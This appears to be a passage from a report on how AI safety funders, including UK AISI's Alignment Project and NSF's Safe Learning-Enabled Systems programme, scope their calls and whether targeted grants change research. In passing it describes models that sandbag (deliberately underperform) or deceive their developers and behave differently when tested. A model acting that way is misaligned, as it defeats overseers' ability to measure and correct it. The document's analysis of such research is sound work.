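In both versions of the agenda, UK AISI promises to make the less detailed parts as detailed as the rest in future versions. Without another funding round, it has less reason to add that detail, and applicants have no call in which to use it.

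### How other funders draw their lists

UK AISI's *Grants* describes an earlier, looser call, the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 and offered awards of up to £200,000 for work on four AI security challenges. Applicants could also propose other innovative topics relevant to safe and secure AI. UK AISI later used similar wording when answering questions about the Alignment Project.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has organised its alignment grants by named research direction for several years. In 2022 it recommended funding for alignment projects that used deep learning, and listed the recipients under headings such as "interpretability", "measuring and forecasting risks" and "techniques for enhancing human feedback". Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* puts the total at $16.6 million. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call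 for technical AI safety research was divided more finely, into 21 research areas, including the theoretical study of inductive biases, meaning the kinds of solution that training tends to favour.

Funders can also limit a call to one part of the field. In 2026, Google DeepMind and Schmidt Sciences backed a call on multi-agent safety, which concerns what can go wrong when AI systems interact. Limiting the subject excludes most unrelated work, but on its own it would still admit a project to stop two warehouse robots from colliding, so the call also needs to pose questions within that subject.

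Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) contains the most exact questions. The AI company offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for fine-tuning models (training them further for a particular purpose). One question is whether developers can fine-tune a model to improve its defensive hacking skills while barely improving its offensive ones. The company proposes training a model on defensive skills and measuring how much both kinds of skill improve. It also warns that the model may only appear worse at attack because it is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) or because its attacking skills are suppressed and would return under pressure. A reviewer could tell in a few minutes whether a proposal addressed this question.

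Thinking Machines sets the loosest boundary of these calls, inviting anyone with a safety project that could use more credits to get in touch. The award itself limits drift somewhat, because fine-tuning credits are of little use for surveying hospital patients. But they would still be quite useful to someone who wants to build a better chatbot and present it as safety research.

| Call | What the list contains | Wording on scope |
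|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, Alignment Project (2025) | Two scope questions and an agenda in 11 areas | "In-scope projects will aim to address either of the following challenges" |
| UK AISI, Challenge Fund (2025) | Four AI security challenges | "other innovative topics relevant to the safe and secure development of AI systems" |
| Open Philanthropy, deep learning projects (2022 awards) | Named research directions | "could help us understand and make progress on AI alignment" |
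| Thinking Machines, safety grants (2026) | Detailed questions, several with a proposed test | "The list is non-exhaustive on purpose" |

Of these calls, only the Alignment Project's agenda limits its scope clearly enough for a reviewer to reject a competent proposal on "safe AI". An open-ended list of topics matters less when awards are small. Thinking Machines loses at most $50,000 in credits on an off-target project, while a single Alignment Project grant can reach £1 million.

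### What the first round paid for

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and funded 60 projects, or about one in 13. The funders and the researchers' institutions have described nine of the awards in enough detail to compare them with the two scope questions. UK AISI describes three, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four that the Canadian research organisation CIFAR supports, and *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* (Stanford MS&E) describes two from Stanford's management science and engineering department.

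In the table below, a project fits on its face if its description identifies a way an AI system might act against people's intentions and its main work would help prevent, measure or explain that behavior.

| Project | What the researchers plan to do | Fits on its face? |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI (LawZero) | Build a system whose verifier has as little agency as possible, to reduce deception and hidden agendas | Yes |
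| Mechanism and information design (Bergemann, Morris and colleagues) | Use the economics of incentives, and control over what an AI remembers, to shape its behaviour | Yes, loosely |
| Game-theoretic guarantees (Jin) | Prove limits on misaligned behaviour when several AI agents work together | Yes |
| Fine-tuning against resistant behaviours (Kong) | Find out whether corrective training is a trustworthy remedy for problems such as deceptive alignment | Yes |
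| Rare-event risks (Jiang) | Estimate failure rates too low for ordinary testing to reveal | Yes |
| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment (Van Roy) | Model how training can produce a misaligned system that poses catastrophic risk | Yes |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences (Duchi, Van Roy and Johari) | Study what data agents need in order to reflect honest human preferences | Yes |
| Precision optimisation (Silverstein and Ganguli) | Make the outcome of training more predictable | Disputed |
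| Simulated physics data (Kahn) | Create data with known underlying parameters, to test how models learn and scale | No |

Seven of the nine projects fit the call if work that measures or explains a risk counts. UK AISI says it wants projects that "develop mitigations", but Jiang's project would measure a risk and Van Roy's would explain one, and neither description promises a mitigation. An assessor who read the phrase literally would exclude both and count only five. That would be a poor reading, because developers can hardly fix a failure they can neither measure nor explain, but the funder's wording permits it.

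Kahn's project has the most doubtful link to alignment. According to Brooks, current theory relies on overly simple data, which makes it hard to tell whether a model has learned the parameters that generated the data. Simulated particle physics would supply data for which researchers know the true answer. This could help interpretability researchers, who need cases where they can check their account of a model against the truth. But the description does not mention misalignment, and the project also concerns scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power. Developers use them to plan more capable models. The full proposal may well explain the connection to alignment, but readers of the public description have to infer it. The four Canadian awards are each worth $165,000 for the first year, so judging by these descriptions, 75% of that money goes to alignment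 research.

These nine awards are not a representative sample of the whole portfolio. UK AISI picked its three to show the range of the work, and the rest are public because particular institutions announced them. Every description was also written after the award, when the authors had good reason to use the funder's vocabulary. Institutions' announcements can also obscure a project's purpose. Amii (2026), the Alberta institute where Kong and Jiang work, announced the awards under the heading of "safer, trustworthy AI". A reader of that heading alone could not tell that Kong's subject includes deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others.

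Even a complete count would not show that naming specific problems kept the funding on the intended research, because UK AISI also recruited alignment researchers to help applicants develop their proposals and ran no comparison call for "safe AI" in general.

### The optimiser

The Stanford project shows how a precise question can still leave room for honest disagreement. An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, during training to reduce the model's errors. Many different sets of weights can do about equally well on the training data yet behave differently in new situations. For example, one set might produce a model that has learned the intended goal, while another produces one that has learned a simpler substitute that happened to earn the same score. With today's optimisers, it is hard to predict which set training will reach.

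Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli plan to test Energy Conserving Descent (ECD), an optimiser that Silverstein developed with G. Bruno De Luca. ECD treats training like a particle moving without friction over a landscape whose height represents the model's error, and its designers can work out how likely the particle is to end up in each region. UK AISI says the researchers will test the method at meaningful scale and examine whether a change to the model's attention blocks, a central component of modern language models, can speed up training and improve performance. They will also study whether they can steer training towards "more complex, aligned solutions rather than simpler, misaligned ones".

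The award can be defended as on target because developers who could choose among the solutions that training might reach could avoid those in which the model has the wrong aims. This would address the cause of misalignment, while most safety methods try to correct or contain a model that already exists. Developers will not adopt a safer optimiser that makes training much slower, so showing that ECD is fast may be necessary for it to do any good. There is also some reason to think that the interest in alignment is not new, since Ganguli was among the interpretability researchers that Open Philanthropy funded in 2022. The project would also have fitted well in the inductive biases area of Open Philanthropy's 2025 call.

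The case against is that a project unrelated to safety would include most of the same experiments. Any developer would like faster training and better performance, including one that intends to use the savings to build a more capable model sooner. De Luca and Silverstein had already developed the method, so an alignment call could have been a convenient way to fund its next test. UK AISI itself describes safer outcomes as the long-term goal, so it is unclear how much of the present grant goes towards them.

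The most serious difficulty is technical. Write p(θ) for the probability that training ends at a particular set of weights θ, and A for all the sets of weights that produce an aligned model. Then:

probability of an aligned model = the sum of p(θ) over every θ in A

ECD is designed to give researchers p, but it does not identify which weights belong to A, and nobody knows how to recognise an aligned model from its weights. The plan to favour complex solutions is meant to get round this by assuming that aligned models tend to be more complex than misaligned ones. That may be true when the misaligned model has learned a crude substitute for its goal. It is less clearly true when the model deceives its developers, because it then has to keep track of its own aims, what the developers want to see and when they are watching. An optimiser that favoured complexity could therefore make deceptive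 models more likely.

This objection concerns whether the project will succeed, not whether it is on target. The steering experiments address the alignment question directly, and the speed experiments are on target only as support for them. If ECD trained models faster but gave no control over the result, the project would have succeeded as machine learning research but failed as alignment research. It would be fair to count the award as on target if the researchers and the funder agreed on that before the work began. If both would call that result a success, the award has funded a better optimiser rather than alignment research.

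The two scope questions could not settle this because they specify a goal but not how directly a project must pursue it. A more exact question would have helped. For instance, UK AISI could have asked whether changing the optimiser can alter how often training produces a model that pursues the wrong goal, in a test where researchers know the right goal. Silverstein and Ganguli could answer that question with their method, unlike a project that measured only training speed.

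### When the questions go out of date

One objection to naming specific problems is that AI changes faster than research programmes do. The Alignment Project published its questions in July 2025, announced awards in February 2026 and recommended that projects last between six months and two years. Researchers could therefore still be working in early 2028 on a question that seemed urgent in 2025, when the systems it concerns may be long out of use. Funders also have to wait until the next call to include newly discovered problems. Emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to misbehave in unrelated ways, was named in a 2025 paper, so no funder could have asked about it in 2022. Thinking Machines included it in its 2026 list.

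Broad headings seem to last longer than detailed questions. "Measuring and forecasting risks" was one of Open Philanthropy's directions in 2022, and Thinking Machines used almost the same words as a heading four years later. Interpretability was on Open Philanthropy's list in 2022 and on UK AISI's in 2025. Detailed questions become outdated, but they do the most to prevent drift. A funder can therefore keep a stable statement of purpose, such as the control and alignment questions, and replace the detailed questions beneath it. Assessors can then compare successive rounds against the same purpose.

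A related objection is that a list can lock in the opinions of the people who wrote it. UK AISI acknowledges that some areas have more detail largely because its own staff and collaborators have worked on them, and says that applicants should not take the detail as a sign of importance. Applicants may do so anyway, and it is easier to write a convincing proposal on debate, where the funder has already set out the subproblems and recent papers, than on an approach that gets a single paragraph. Concentrating on underrated areas suits a small fund that fills gaps left by others. It is riskier when the fund is larger than the previous year's spending by the field's biggest philanthropic donor, because a mistaken judgement about what the field underrates could then redirect a good part of its effort.

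The usual remedy is an open clause, which works well if it relaxes only the choice of problem. UK AISI's stricter wording allows applications based on ideas the drafters never considered, provided they bear on what an AI system might attempt. The wording "Innovative topics relevant to AI safety" also relaxes the purpose, which readmits work the list was meant to exclude. A funder could make the clause safer by requiring applicants outside the list to write their own question in the same form as the listed ones, with a system, a failure and a result that would count as an answer. This would make it harder to relabel other work as safety research, while adding little burden for researchers with a real alternative. It would also give the funder candidate questions for the next list.

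The other remedy is to revise the agenda often, but this depends on the funder running another call. The Alignment Project's £27 million round took about seven months from launch to awards and has not been followed by another. Smaller, more regular calls would let a funder drop questions that research has answered or made obsolete, though they suit projects that need a few months and some computing credits better than those that need a new research group. A funder that can afford only one large round could still publish corrections to its agenda afterwards, which researchers applying elsewhere and other funders drafting their own calls could use.

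## Whether targeted calls change what researchers do

A list of exact questions keeps money on the intended problem only if researchers respond with relevant work. Some calls mainly fund people who already work on the problem. Others draw in researchers who would otherwise have studied something else. A call can also lead researchers to reword their proposals without changing the work they plan to do.

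Proposals may look much the same whether or not a call changes what researchers do. To tell the difference, an assessor has to compare what applicants published before the call with what they publish after the award.

| Effect of the call | Papers before the call | Proposal | Papers after the award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting | On the problem | On the problem | On the problem |
| Moving | On something else | On the problem | On the problem |
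| Relabelling | On something else | Worded as if on the problem | On something else |

A reviewer can tell from an applicant's record whether a call has selected someone who already worked on the topic. Whether a researcher has moved to the topic or only relabelled old work is unclear until the later papers appear, after the money has been spent. Even then, someone who honestly tried the new problem, got nowhere and published only on the old one looks the same as someone who relabelled. Some researchers would also have changed topic without the call, so an assessor needs to know what similar applicants did after they were turned down.

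A funding call can select researchers who already work on the problem or move others into it. Both can give a programme the same share of on-target research, but only moving researchers adds people to the field. Funding people already working on the problem can still add research if they were short of money. If another funder would have paid them anyway, the call has mostly saved that funder money.

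Getting researchers to change topics is hard because few leave their original one. Those who do tend to move gradually and take favourite subjects with them, according to *Advancing the Science of Science* (2017), Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's account of a study of scientists' changing interests.

### The price of a change of direction

Kyle Myers (2020), an economist, estimated in *The Elasticity of Science* how much money it takes to get scientists to change research topics. He studied NIH calls that reserve money for a particular topic. A typical call offered $2–3 million for a subject such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children, according to *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, a summary Myers wrote before the paper was published. Scientists who disliked the topic could propose their own ideas in NIH's open competitions.

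Myers needed to know how far each call lay from each scientist's past work. He compared the call's text with the scientist's publications, using an algorithm that the US National Library of Medicine uses to find related articles. For each topic j in a document x, the algorithm calculates a weight:

weight of topic j in document x = λ × √(1 ÷ f)

Here λ depends on how often the topic comes up in the document, and f is how common the topic is across all documents. The similarity of two documents is the sum, over all topics, of the product of their two weights. Each weight includes the square root of 1 ÷ f, so the product includes 1 ÷ f, and a shared topic that is 100 times rarer adds 100 times as much to the score, other things being equal. Two papers that both discuss an obscure monkey virus therefore score as much more similar than two that both discuss cells. Applicants could not raise this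 score by borrowing the call's vocabulary, because it was based on what they had already published.

He then modelled the decision to apply. In simplified form:

chance that a scientist applies = effect of similarity + effect of the money on offer + effect of expected rivals + other features of the scientist and the call

A call that offers more money attracts more applicants, and the added competition makes it less attractive to each scientist. Myers couldn't observe how much competition scientists expected, so he estimated it. He predicted each scientist's chance of applying from the money offered and the call's similarity to their work, then added up those chances for each call. In the online appendix to Myers's *The Elasticity of Science*, including this estimate raises the measured effect of money by roughly 70–90%. Leaving out competition would therefore understate how much scientists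 respond to money.

The model in *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) covers 20.2 million pairings of a scientist with a call. The average chance that the scientist applied was about 1 in 1,800. The similarity of a scientist's work to the call affected applications far more than money did, and being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. This is the pattern we would expect if calls select scientists who already do similar work.

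Comparing the two effects implies that NIH would have to offer about four times the expected funding to make a scientist equally willing to take a project one standard deviation further from past work. One standard deviation is a small step. In the appendix's example, a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A close next project would be a dengue vaccine trial in the same species, and an average one would test a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, which is still a vaccine trial in monkeys.

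The awards that Myers compared averaged about $1.9 million over their lifetime. If a scientist had a one-in-five chance of winning one, the expected funding would be $380,000. Quadrupling that to $1.52 million would take a $7.6 million grant at the same odds, or a four-in-five chance of winning the original grant. Targeted awards were only about 8% larger than open awards in the same research area and year, and about 12% larger when Myers compared awards to the same scientist.

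Scientists are reluctant to change topics partly because of equipment, since a single piece of biomedical equipment can cost over $100,000. Some of their knowledge also loses its value outside their specialism, and they like their own topics. The fourfold figure may also reflect some dislike of the particular subjects NIH chose. Staff told Myers that they use targeted calls to fill gaps in the portfolio, and a gap may exist because scientists find the subject unpromising. Lobbying and pressure from Congress probably push NIH the other way, towards subjects with better scientific prospects.

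Some scientists did change topics. In his earlier summary, Myers compared scientists whose proposals were of equal quality but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the call's objectives. This is good evidence that targeted grants don't only lead scientists to relabel their existing work, since the winners' papers would then have been no closer than the losers'. It is weaker evidence that scientists changed topics, because some winners may already have been working on the topic and stayed while the losers left. The effect faded after four to five years.

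Myers also found that targeted grants were no less productive than open ones. With the fullest set of controls, winning either kind raised the average impact factor of the journals a scientist published in (a measure of how often a journal's articles are cited) by about 7%. With fewer controls, the gain was 16% for targeted grants and 8% for open ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Myers concludes that the benefits of targeted calls may outweigh their extra cost because more productive scientists pursue them. For a safety funder, this is mildly reassuring about the quality of the research that targeted calls produce, but not about whether it is relevant to safety.

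Researchers may change topics more readily when they lose funding than when they are offered it. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) followed US scientists who had collaborated with colleagues in China and then found grants harder to win as relations worsened. Those who kept their topics lost more funding than comparable scientists without such ties, while those who switched showed no significant difference in federal funding. Switching may have protected them, or the scientists able to switch may already have been better at raising money.

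### Larger and longer grants

If switching topics is difficult, a funder might try to encourage it with bigger or longer grants. Myers and Tham (2023) tested this in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, using a survey of 4,175 professors at about 150 major US research institutions. Each professor imagined receiving a grant of random size, from $100,000 to $2 million, and random length, from two to ten years. They could spend it on any research, and chose the two most important changes it would let them make from a list of five.

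| Change the grant would allow | Share of professors choosing it |
|---|---|
| Increase the size of ongoing projects | 61% |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% |
| Increase speed | 36% |
| Pursue projects less related to current work | 33% |
| Increase accuracy or reliability | 17% |

Larger grants made professors more likely to expand existing projects and less likely to choose work further from their own. Longer grants made them more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. But changing a grant's size or length by a realistic 15–30% altered the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

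The grants in the survey had no required topic, so the results don't contradict the finding that money can shift research somewhat when a call requires a particular subject. They suggest that a funder who raises award sizes without narrowing the topic will mostly get more of what the recipients already do. Myers and Tham conclude that grant design affects who applies more than how the winners behave. On average, professors would give up only about $50,000 to extend a grant by a year, so a long, modest grant would put off many of them. It might still suit a funder who wants to attract the minority who value the extra time.

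The professors were answering questions about hypothetical money, and only 3.3% of those contacted completed the survey. The low response rate is less worrying because the respondents closely resembled the rest on institutional funding, grants and publications.

### Evidence of relabelling

Much of the evidence on relabelling comes from interviews. For *The art of getting funded*, Laudel (2006) interviewed experimental physicists at Australian and German universities, where shrinking budgets had left researchers more dependent on outside money. The physicists had developed strategies for choosing funders and adapting their research. These strategies varied with each country's funding conditions and between top scientists and the rest.

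*The Art of Getting Funded* reports that some of the researchers' adaptations affected the content of their work, including its quality and how innovative it was. Funders should therefore not assume that applicants change only their wording, or that changes to the work will improve it. Laudel expects the findings to hold in other resource-intensive fields that have moved from steady institutional funding to competitive grants. Research that involves training large models fits that description better than research that proves theorems about them.

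In a later review, *Governing Science*, Gläser and Laudel (2016) found that "window dressing" plays an important part in attempts to win money, but thought there was little doubt that targeted funding also increases research on the intended topics. They could say much less about how the research changes, because few studies had examined this. The selection process makes it harder to change topics, since reviewers favour proposals close to an applicant's existing expertise. Researchers therefore "bootleg" money from existing grants to start something new.

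Bootlegging makes a funder's records misleading about what its grants pay for. A researcher may use an image recognition grant for their first experiments on deceptive models and an alignment grant for their next project on image recognition.

Researchers also seem more likely to relabel their existing work when they badly need money for it. Gläser and Laudel describe a comparison by Leydesdorff and Gauthier of national priority programmes in Canada and the Netherlands. Canadian scientists appear to have used the programmes as another source of support for existing research, while Dutch scientists used them to expand their specialties in line with the chosen priorities. Leydesdorff and Gauthier attribute the difference to a better integrated Dutch system and to spare resources, such as lump-sum funding, which let researchers add new work without abandoning the old. If this explanation is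 right, a funder that cuts general computing grants while announcing a new safety call is likely to receive relabelled computing proposals.

Large collections of documents allow a rougher test. *Evolution of public funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (Fajardo-Ortiz, Thijs and colleagues, 2023) used a text classifier to sort 26,510 European and American health projects by type, from basic biology to health policy. EU policymakers had been pressing for research closer to patients. In the EU's 2007–2013 research programme, collaborative projects were spread fairly evenly across most types. Under its successor, Horizon 2020, fewer than 5% were basic biomedical projects and more than a third concerned health management and policy.

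The resulting papers also moved away from basic research, but less than the project descriptions did. Basic biomedical research remained a substantial part of what the EU teams published. Grants from the European Research Council, which sets no topics, stayed over 80% basic throughout, so the change in project descriptions probably came from the calls rather than from a general trend in European science.

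Relabelling would produce a gap between project descriptions and papers, but the gap could also arise if basic experiments yield more papers or if a clinical project has to do laboratory work first. Abstracts for funders are also written differently from abstracts for journals, and the classifier agreed with experts on only 82% of the project descriptions it was checked against. Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues attribute the gap to the cumulative nature of science and to what journals reward. Because they compared whole programmes, they could not tell whether individual researchers had changed direction or the calls had attracted different people.

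Safety funders should avoid judging a programme by its project abstracts. Applicants wrote the abstracts to win the money, so any estimate based on them of the share of projects that are on target will probably be too high.

### When few people work on the problem

If calls mostly select researchers who already work on a problem, a precise call on a neglected problem will get few strong applicants. In the sample Myers used to study productivity, the average targeted application was in a pool of about 25, and the average open application was in a pool of about 367. Reviewers also rated the targeted applications slightly worse, though these went to separate panels, which may have scored more harshly.

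When a call attracts few applicants, the funder comes under pressure to widen it. Suppose a funder has £10 million for 20 equal grants on detecting deception in language models, but only eight proposals are good enough. The programme manager has £6 million left, and the finance department wants it spent. The manager reopens the call for "robust and trustworthy AI", receives 200 proposals and funds the best 12, of which two concern deception. The funder has now spent the whole budget, but only half of the 20 grants are on deception, and the second round cost £3 million for each of the two extra deception projects.

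A call's scope can also widen during drafting. After the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, Congress asked for research on the virus. NIH included a Zika vaccine in a call for "Countermeasures Against Select Pathogens," which also covered many resistant bacteria and emerging viruses. Myers notes that NIH's targeted calls rarely stick to a single topic. There may have been good scientific reasons for the breadth, but anyone judging the call by what Congress asked for would have to count the Zika grants separately.

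A funder could instead pay researchers to change fields. In 2019 Myers knew of no grant meant only to let scientists change their laboratory's focus, since funders almost always expect results from the new work. An alignment funder could offer a cryptographer or an economist a year's salary and a mentor, then invite a full proposal at the end. Some would go back to their old subject after the year, but that would cost much less than a three-year project that was never about alignment, and the funder would find out sooner. The effect of NIH's targeted grants faded within about five years, so a funder who wants people to stay has to plan for how they will be funded afterwards.

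### Moving into alignment from elsewhere in AI

The fourfold figure probably overstates the cost of switching topics within AI. A biologist who changes organism may need new animals, equipment and permits, but a machine learning researcher can often study sandbagging with the computers, code and open models she already uses. The theorists the Alignment Project hoped to attract need very little equipment. Newcomers of either kind would still need months of reading to learn which problems matter and why earlier attempts failed.

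The same flexibility also makes it easy to relabel existing work. Researchers can describe an experiment on making a model follow instructions more reliably as a product improvement in one document and as alignment research in another, without changing the code. So even if researchers can easily switch topics, a call may not lead any of them to do so.

Salaries are another difference. In Myers's model, the value of a scientist's alternatives is fixed after accounting for the person and the year. That is reasonable when the main alternative is another NIH competition. In AI, the alternative may be a company job that pays several times an academic salary, and a larger research grant does little to close that gap if university pay scales limit the researcher's pay. If researchers are comparing salaries rather than research budgets, doubling grants may bring in few new people. Fellowships that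 pay people directly would test this.

The Alignment Project's 800-odd applications show that a well-funded call can attract many applicants, but the total does not separate newcomers from people already in the field. To find out whether the call changed what applicants work on, UK AISI could compare their papers from before July 2025 with those from the two years after the awards, both for the funded teams and for those that narrowly missed. AI researchers often post results within months, so the comparison would take less time than it did in biomedicine. People, rather than a word-matching algorithm, would have to read the papers and judge what the experiments tested.

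## Exclusion rules and mandatory safety plans in the US Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme

In February 2023, NSF offered $20 million over two years through its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. It listed the work it would not fund as well as the problems it wanted solved, and it required every applicant to explain in a set form how a system would be safe. A learning-enabled system is any system with machine learning components, so the term covers delivery drones as well as chatbots.

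Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million, filed the grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", and expected NSF to pass the money on to foundational projects on guaranteeing the safety of machine learning systems. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, was the third partner.

NSF's 2023 call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, allowed proposals on misalignment and interpretability but did not require applicants to address either. NSF listed "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the behaviours that developers must prevent. This is close to what alignment researchers mean by misalignment. NSF also noted that safety may sometimes require new methods for inspecting the internal logic of trained models, which is interpretability research. Applicants could instead choose robustness or reliability under uncertainty,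 and could study systems in healthcare, finance, criminal justice or robotics.

### What NSF ruled out

NSF put four kinds of proposal out of scope:

- those that apply existing machine learning methods without dealing with safety characteristics such as robustness and uncertainty
- those that study learning-enabled systems without also focusing on their safety
- those that increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of better scores on ordinary measures such as accuracy
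- those that secure learning-enabled systems against adversaries

The rule on downstream effects excludes ordinary engineering that improves safety only as a by-product of better performance. A car with a more accurate pedestrian detector will probably hit fewer people, so its designers can truthfully call their work safety research. But carmakers already have good reason to pay for accuracy, so safety funding for the same work would add little.

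The rule is harder to apply when a project improves both. *No Bad Surprises* (Saisubramanian, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) describes a project from the programme that aims to prevent failures such as a self-driving car swerving dangerously to avoid traffic cones. One early result is a system that lets a robot find its way through a city without a detailed map, which the researchers tested on a 2 km route. They train it to match human preferences about how a robot should move, so it is relevant to preventing such failures, but it would also be useful to a delivery company. Whether it raises safety "primarily" through better navigation depends on how many failures it prevents that an equally good navigation system would not.

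NSF gave no reason for excluding work on adversaries, but it may have wanted to avoid duplicating the computer security research it already funded through other programmes. The boundary was not always clear in practice. Hanghang Tong leads a project in the programme on graph neural networks, which learn from connected data such as payments between accounts. He counts fraudsters who change tactics to get past a detector, whom most people would call adversaries, as a "dataset shift" (Adams, 2024, *Illinois team receives NSF grant for safe graph neural networks*). *Long-Term Safety for Human-AI Ecosystem* (Zhang, 2025) similarly includes people who manipulate their data to get a favourable decision from an algorithm.

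Neither project necessarily broke the rule, since both also deal with unintentional changes. But the examples suggest that an applicant could keep some work on adversaries in a proposal by describing it as robustness. The exclusion may also have put off researchers in AI control, who often treat the model itself as the adversary.

### Separating safety gains from performance gains

NSF did not tell reviewers how to decide whether a safety gain came mainly from better performance. A year later, *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) offered a way to measure something similar using benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing language models. Ren and colleagues combined each model's results on ordinary benchmarks into one capability score, using the weighted average that best captured the differences between models. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched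 their ranking on capability.

More capable models did better on many safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A developer could raise its TruthfulQA score by building a stronger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which is what the paper's title refers to. More capable models looked less safe on tests of knowledge useful for making weapons, so a developer could not improve those scores just by building a stronger model.

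A funder could adapt this idea to individual projects:

safety gain beyond performance = measured safety gain − safety gain expected from better performance alone

Suppose that, across existing vision systems, road hazard detection rises by half a percentage point for each percentage point of accuracy. A project raises accuracy by four points and hazard detection by three. The accuracy gain alone would explain two of those three points, and the project's safety methods may have added the third. Because two-thirds of the gain in hazard detection is a downstream effect of better performance, NSF's rule would exclude the project.

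Reviewers could not do this calculation for a proposal because the results do not exist yet, but they could require applicants to name one safety measure and one performance measure, say how the two are usually correlated, and report both at the end. The method also needs results from many comparable systems, which exist for language models but not for robots that help people at home. It tests only whether a gain is separate from performance, so a project can pass by improving something unrelated to the funder's problem. Thinking Machines' 2026 question about hacking skills relies on the same kind of comparison.

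### Four compulsory sections

NSF also required every 15-page project description to include four sections under exact headings. Staff would return a proposal without review if any section was missing.

| Section | What NSF required | What a team might write about a rescue robot (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Components | The learned parts of the system, and why they suit it | A vision model that judges whether the ground will bear the robot's weight |
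| Rationale | A plain-language account of what safety means for the whole system, and why it matters | The robot must not fall on a casualty |
| Safety Plan | The conditions under which the system is safe, and techniques for establishing how safe it is | Slopes below 20 degrees, with software that searches for terrain likely to cause a fall |
| Validation | A plan to test the claims in simulation and on prototypes or real systems | 10,000 simulated rescues, then trials on rubble |

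Foundation projects could receive up to $800,000, and Synergy projects up to $1.5 million. Synergy proposals had to include an experiment on an actual learning-enabled system, or staff would return them without review.

NSF used the four sections as review criteria alongside its two usual ones, which do not cover a proposal's fit with the programme. This was a stronger safeguard than a clerical check for headings because reviewers could mark down an elegant machine learning proposal for a weak Safety Plan.

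The headings still left applicants some freedom over what to put under them. NSF asked for "end-to-end" safety, which most engineers would take to mean the safety of a whole system rather than of each part. Nikolai Matni, who won a first-round grant with George Pappas, said they "took a slightly different tack" (Mallon, 2023, *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*). Their project links the design of a system to its later use. For example, a robot that slips on oil collects data for the next version. The idea is sensible, but the award shows that applicants could redefine one of the call's central terms and still get funding.

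Applicants could also borrow the call's wording. NSF wrote that engineers usually test machine learning systems "pointwise with respect to a fixed test set", and that this gives limited assurance in unprecedented conditions. Almost the same sentence appears in the abstract of a second-round award, *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, reproduced on CPS-VO, a website for researchers on computer-controlled machinery. Researchers with a new idea also echo the funder's language, so the wording does not show whether the team relabelled old work. The abstract ends with NSF's standard statement that the project passed review on intellectual merit and broader impacts, but does not include its scores on the four extra criteria.

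The sections probably favoured some fields over others. Engineers who design control systems can write a Safety Plan almost from habit. Choi, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Learning of Safety Certificates*, work with an aircraft whose state x includes its airspeed and the angle of its flight path. A function l(x) measures how far the aircraft is inside its limits, and falls below zero when it breaks one. V(x) is the smallest margin the aircraft will reach from that state if its controller does as well as possible. Then:

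safe set = all states x for which V(x) ≥ 0

From any state in the safe set, the controller can keep the aircraft within its limits. A team studying deceptive language models has no equivalent of l(x), the function that defines those limits.

NSF accepted safety claims based on experiments, so that team could have proposed a deception detector with a measured error rate, but it would still have had to describe the conditions under which the rate holds. Those conditions would be very hard to state for a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. The Safety Plan was therefore easiest to write for systems that engineers already knew how to specify.

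### Partners who could observe but not choose

NSF ran the review and made every award decision. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe and had access to the proposals, panel summaries and anonymised reviews. NSF also promised to share the projects' annual and final reports with both organisations.

There are good reasons to keep a donor out of the decision. If Open Philanthropy had chosen the winners, it would have controlled three times as much public money as the $5 million it contributed. The partners' employees also could not take part in proposals, even by writing a letter of support. This rule prevented favouritism, but it also kept applicants away from the people best able to explain the co-funder's concern. In the Alignment Project, by contrast, each backer may score applications by its own criteria.

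The partners had little chance to act on what they observed. NSF set both deadlines, in May 2023 and January 2024, in a single call and did not revise the text between them. The first winners were public by December 2023. If the partners thought too few of these winners worked on advanced AI, they could tell NSF staff, but second-round applicants were already writing to the same instructions. The partners' main remaining option was to decline to fund another programme. NSF's web page for the programme, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, now lists the call as archived.

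### What the programme funded

NSF announced 11 first-round projects worth $10.9 million, slightly more than the nine awards and $10 million it had planned for the year. The table below sorts them by the system they study.

| First-round project | Institutions | System studied |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-based safety supervisor | Princeton | Vehicles and robots |
| Specification-guided reinforcement learning | Pennsylvania | Vehicles and robots |
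| Guaranteed tubes for safe learning | Illinois, South Carolina | Vehicles and robots |
| Offline design and online adaptation | Pennsylvania, Berkeley | Vehicles and robots |
| CRASH, stress tests for driving software | Virginia | Vehicles and robots |
| Qualitative and quantitative safety assessment | Nebraska, Augusta | Vehicles and robots |
| Safety under distributional shift | Virginia Tech, Berkeley | Power systems |
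| Theory of generative AI safety | Harvard | Generative models |
| Safety constraints in sequential generation | UCLA, Illinois | Generative models |
| Safety-aware learning in the wild | Wisconsin–Madison | Machine learning in general |
| Distributional reinforcement learning | Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | Machine learning in general |

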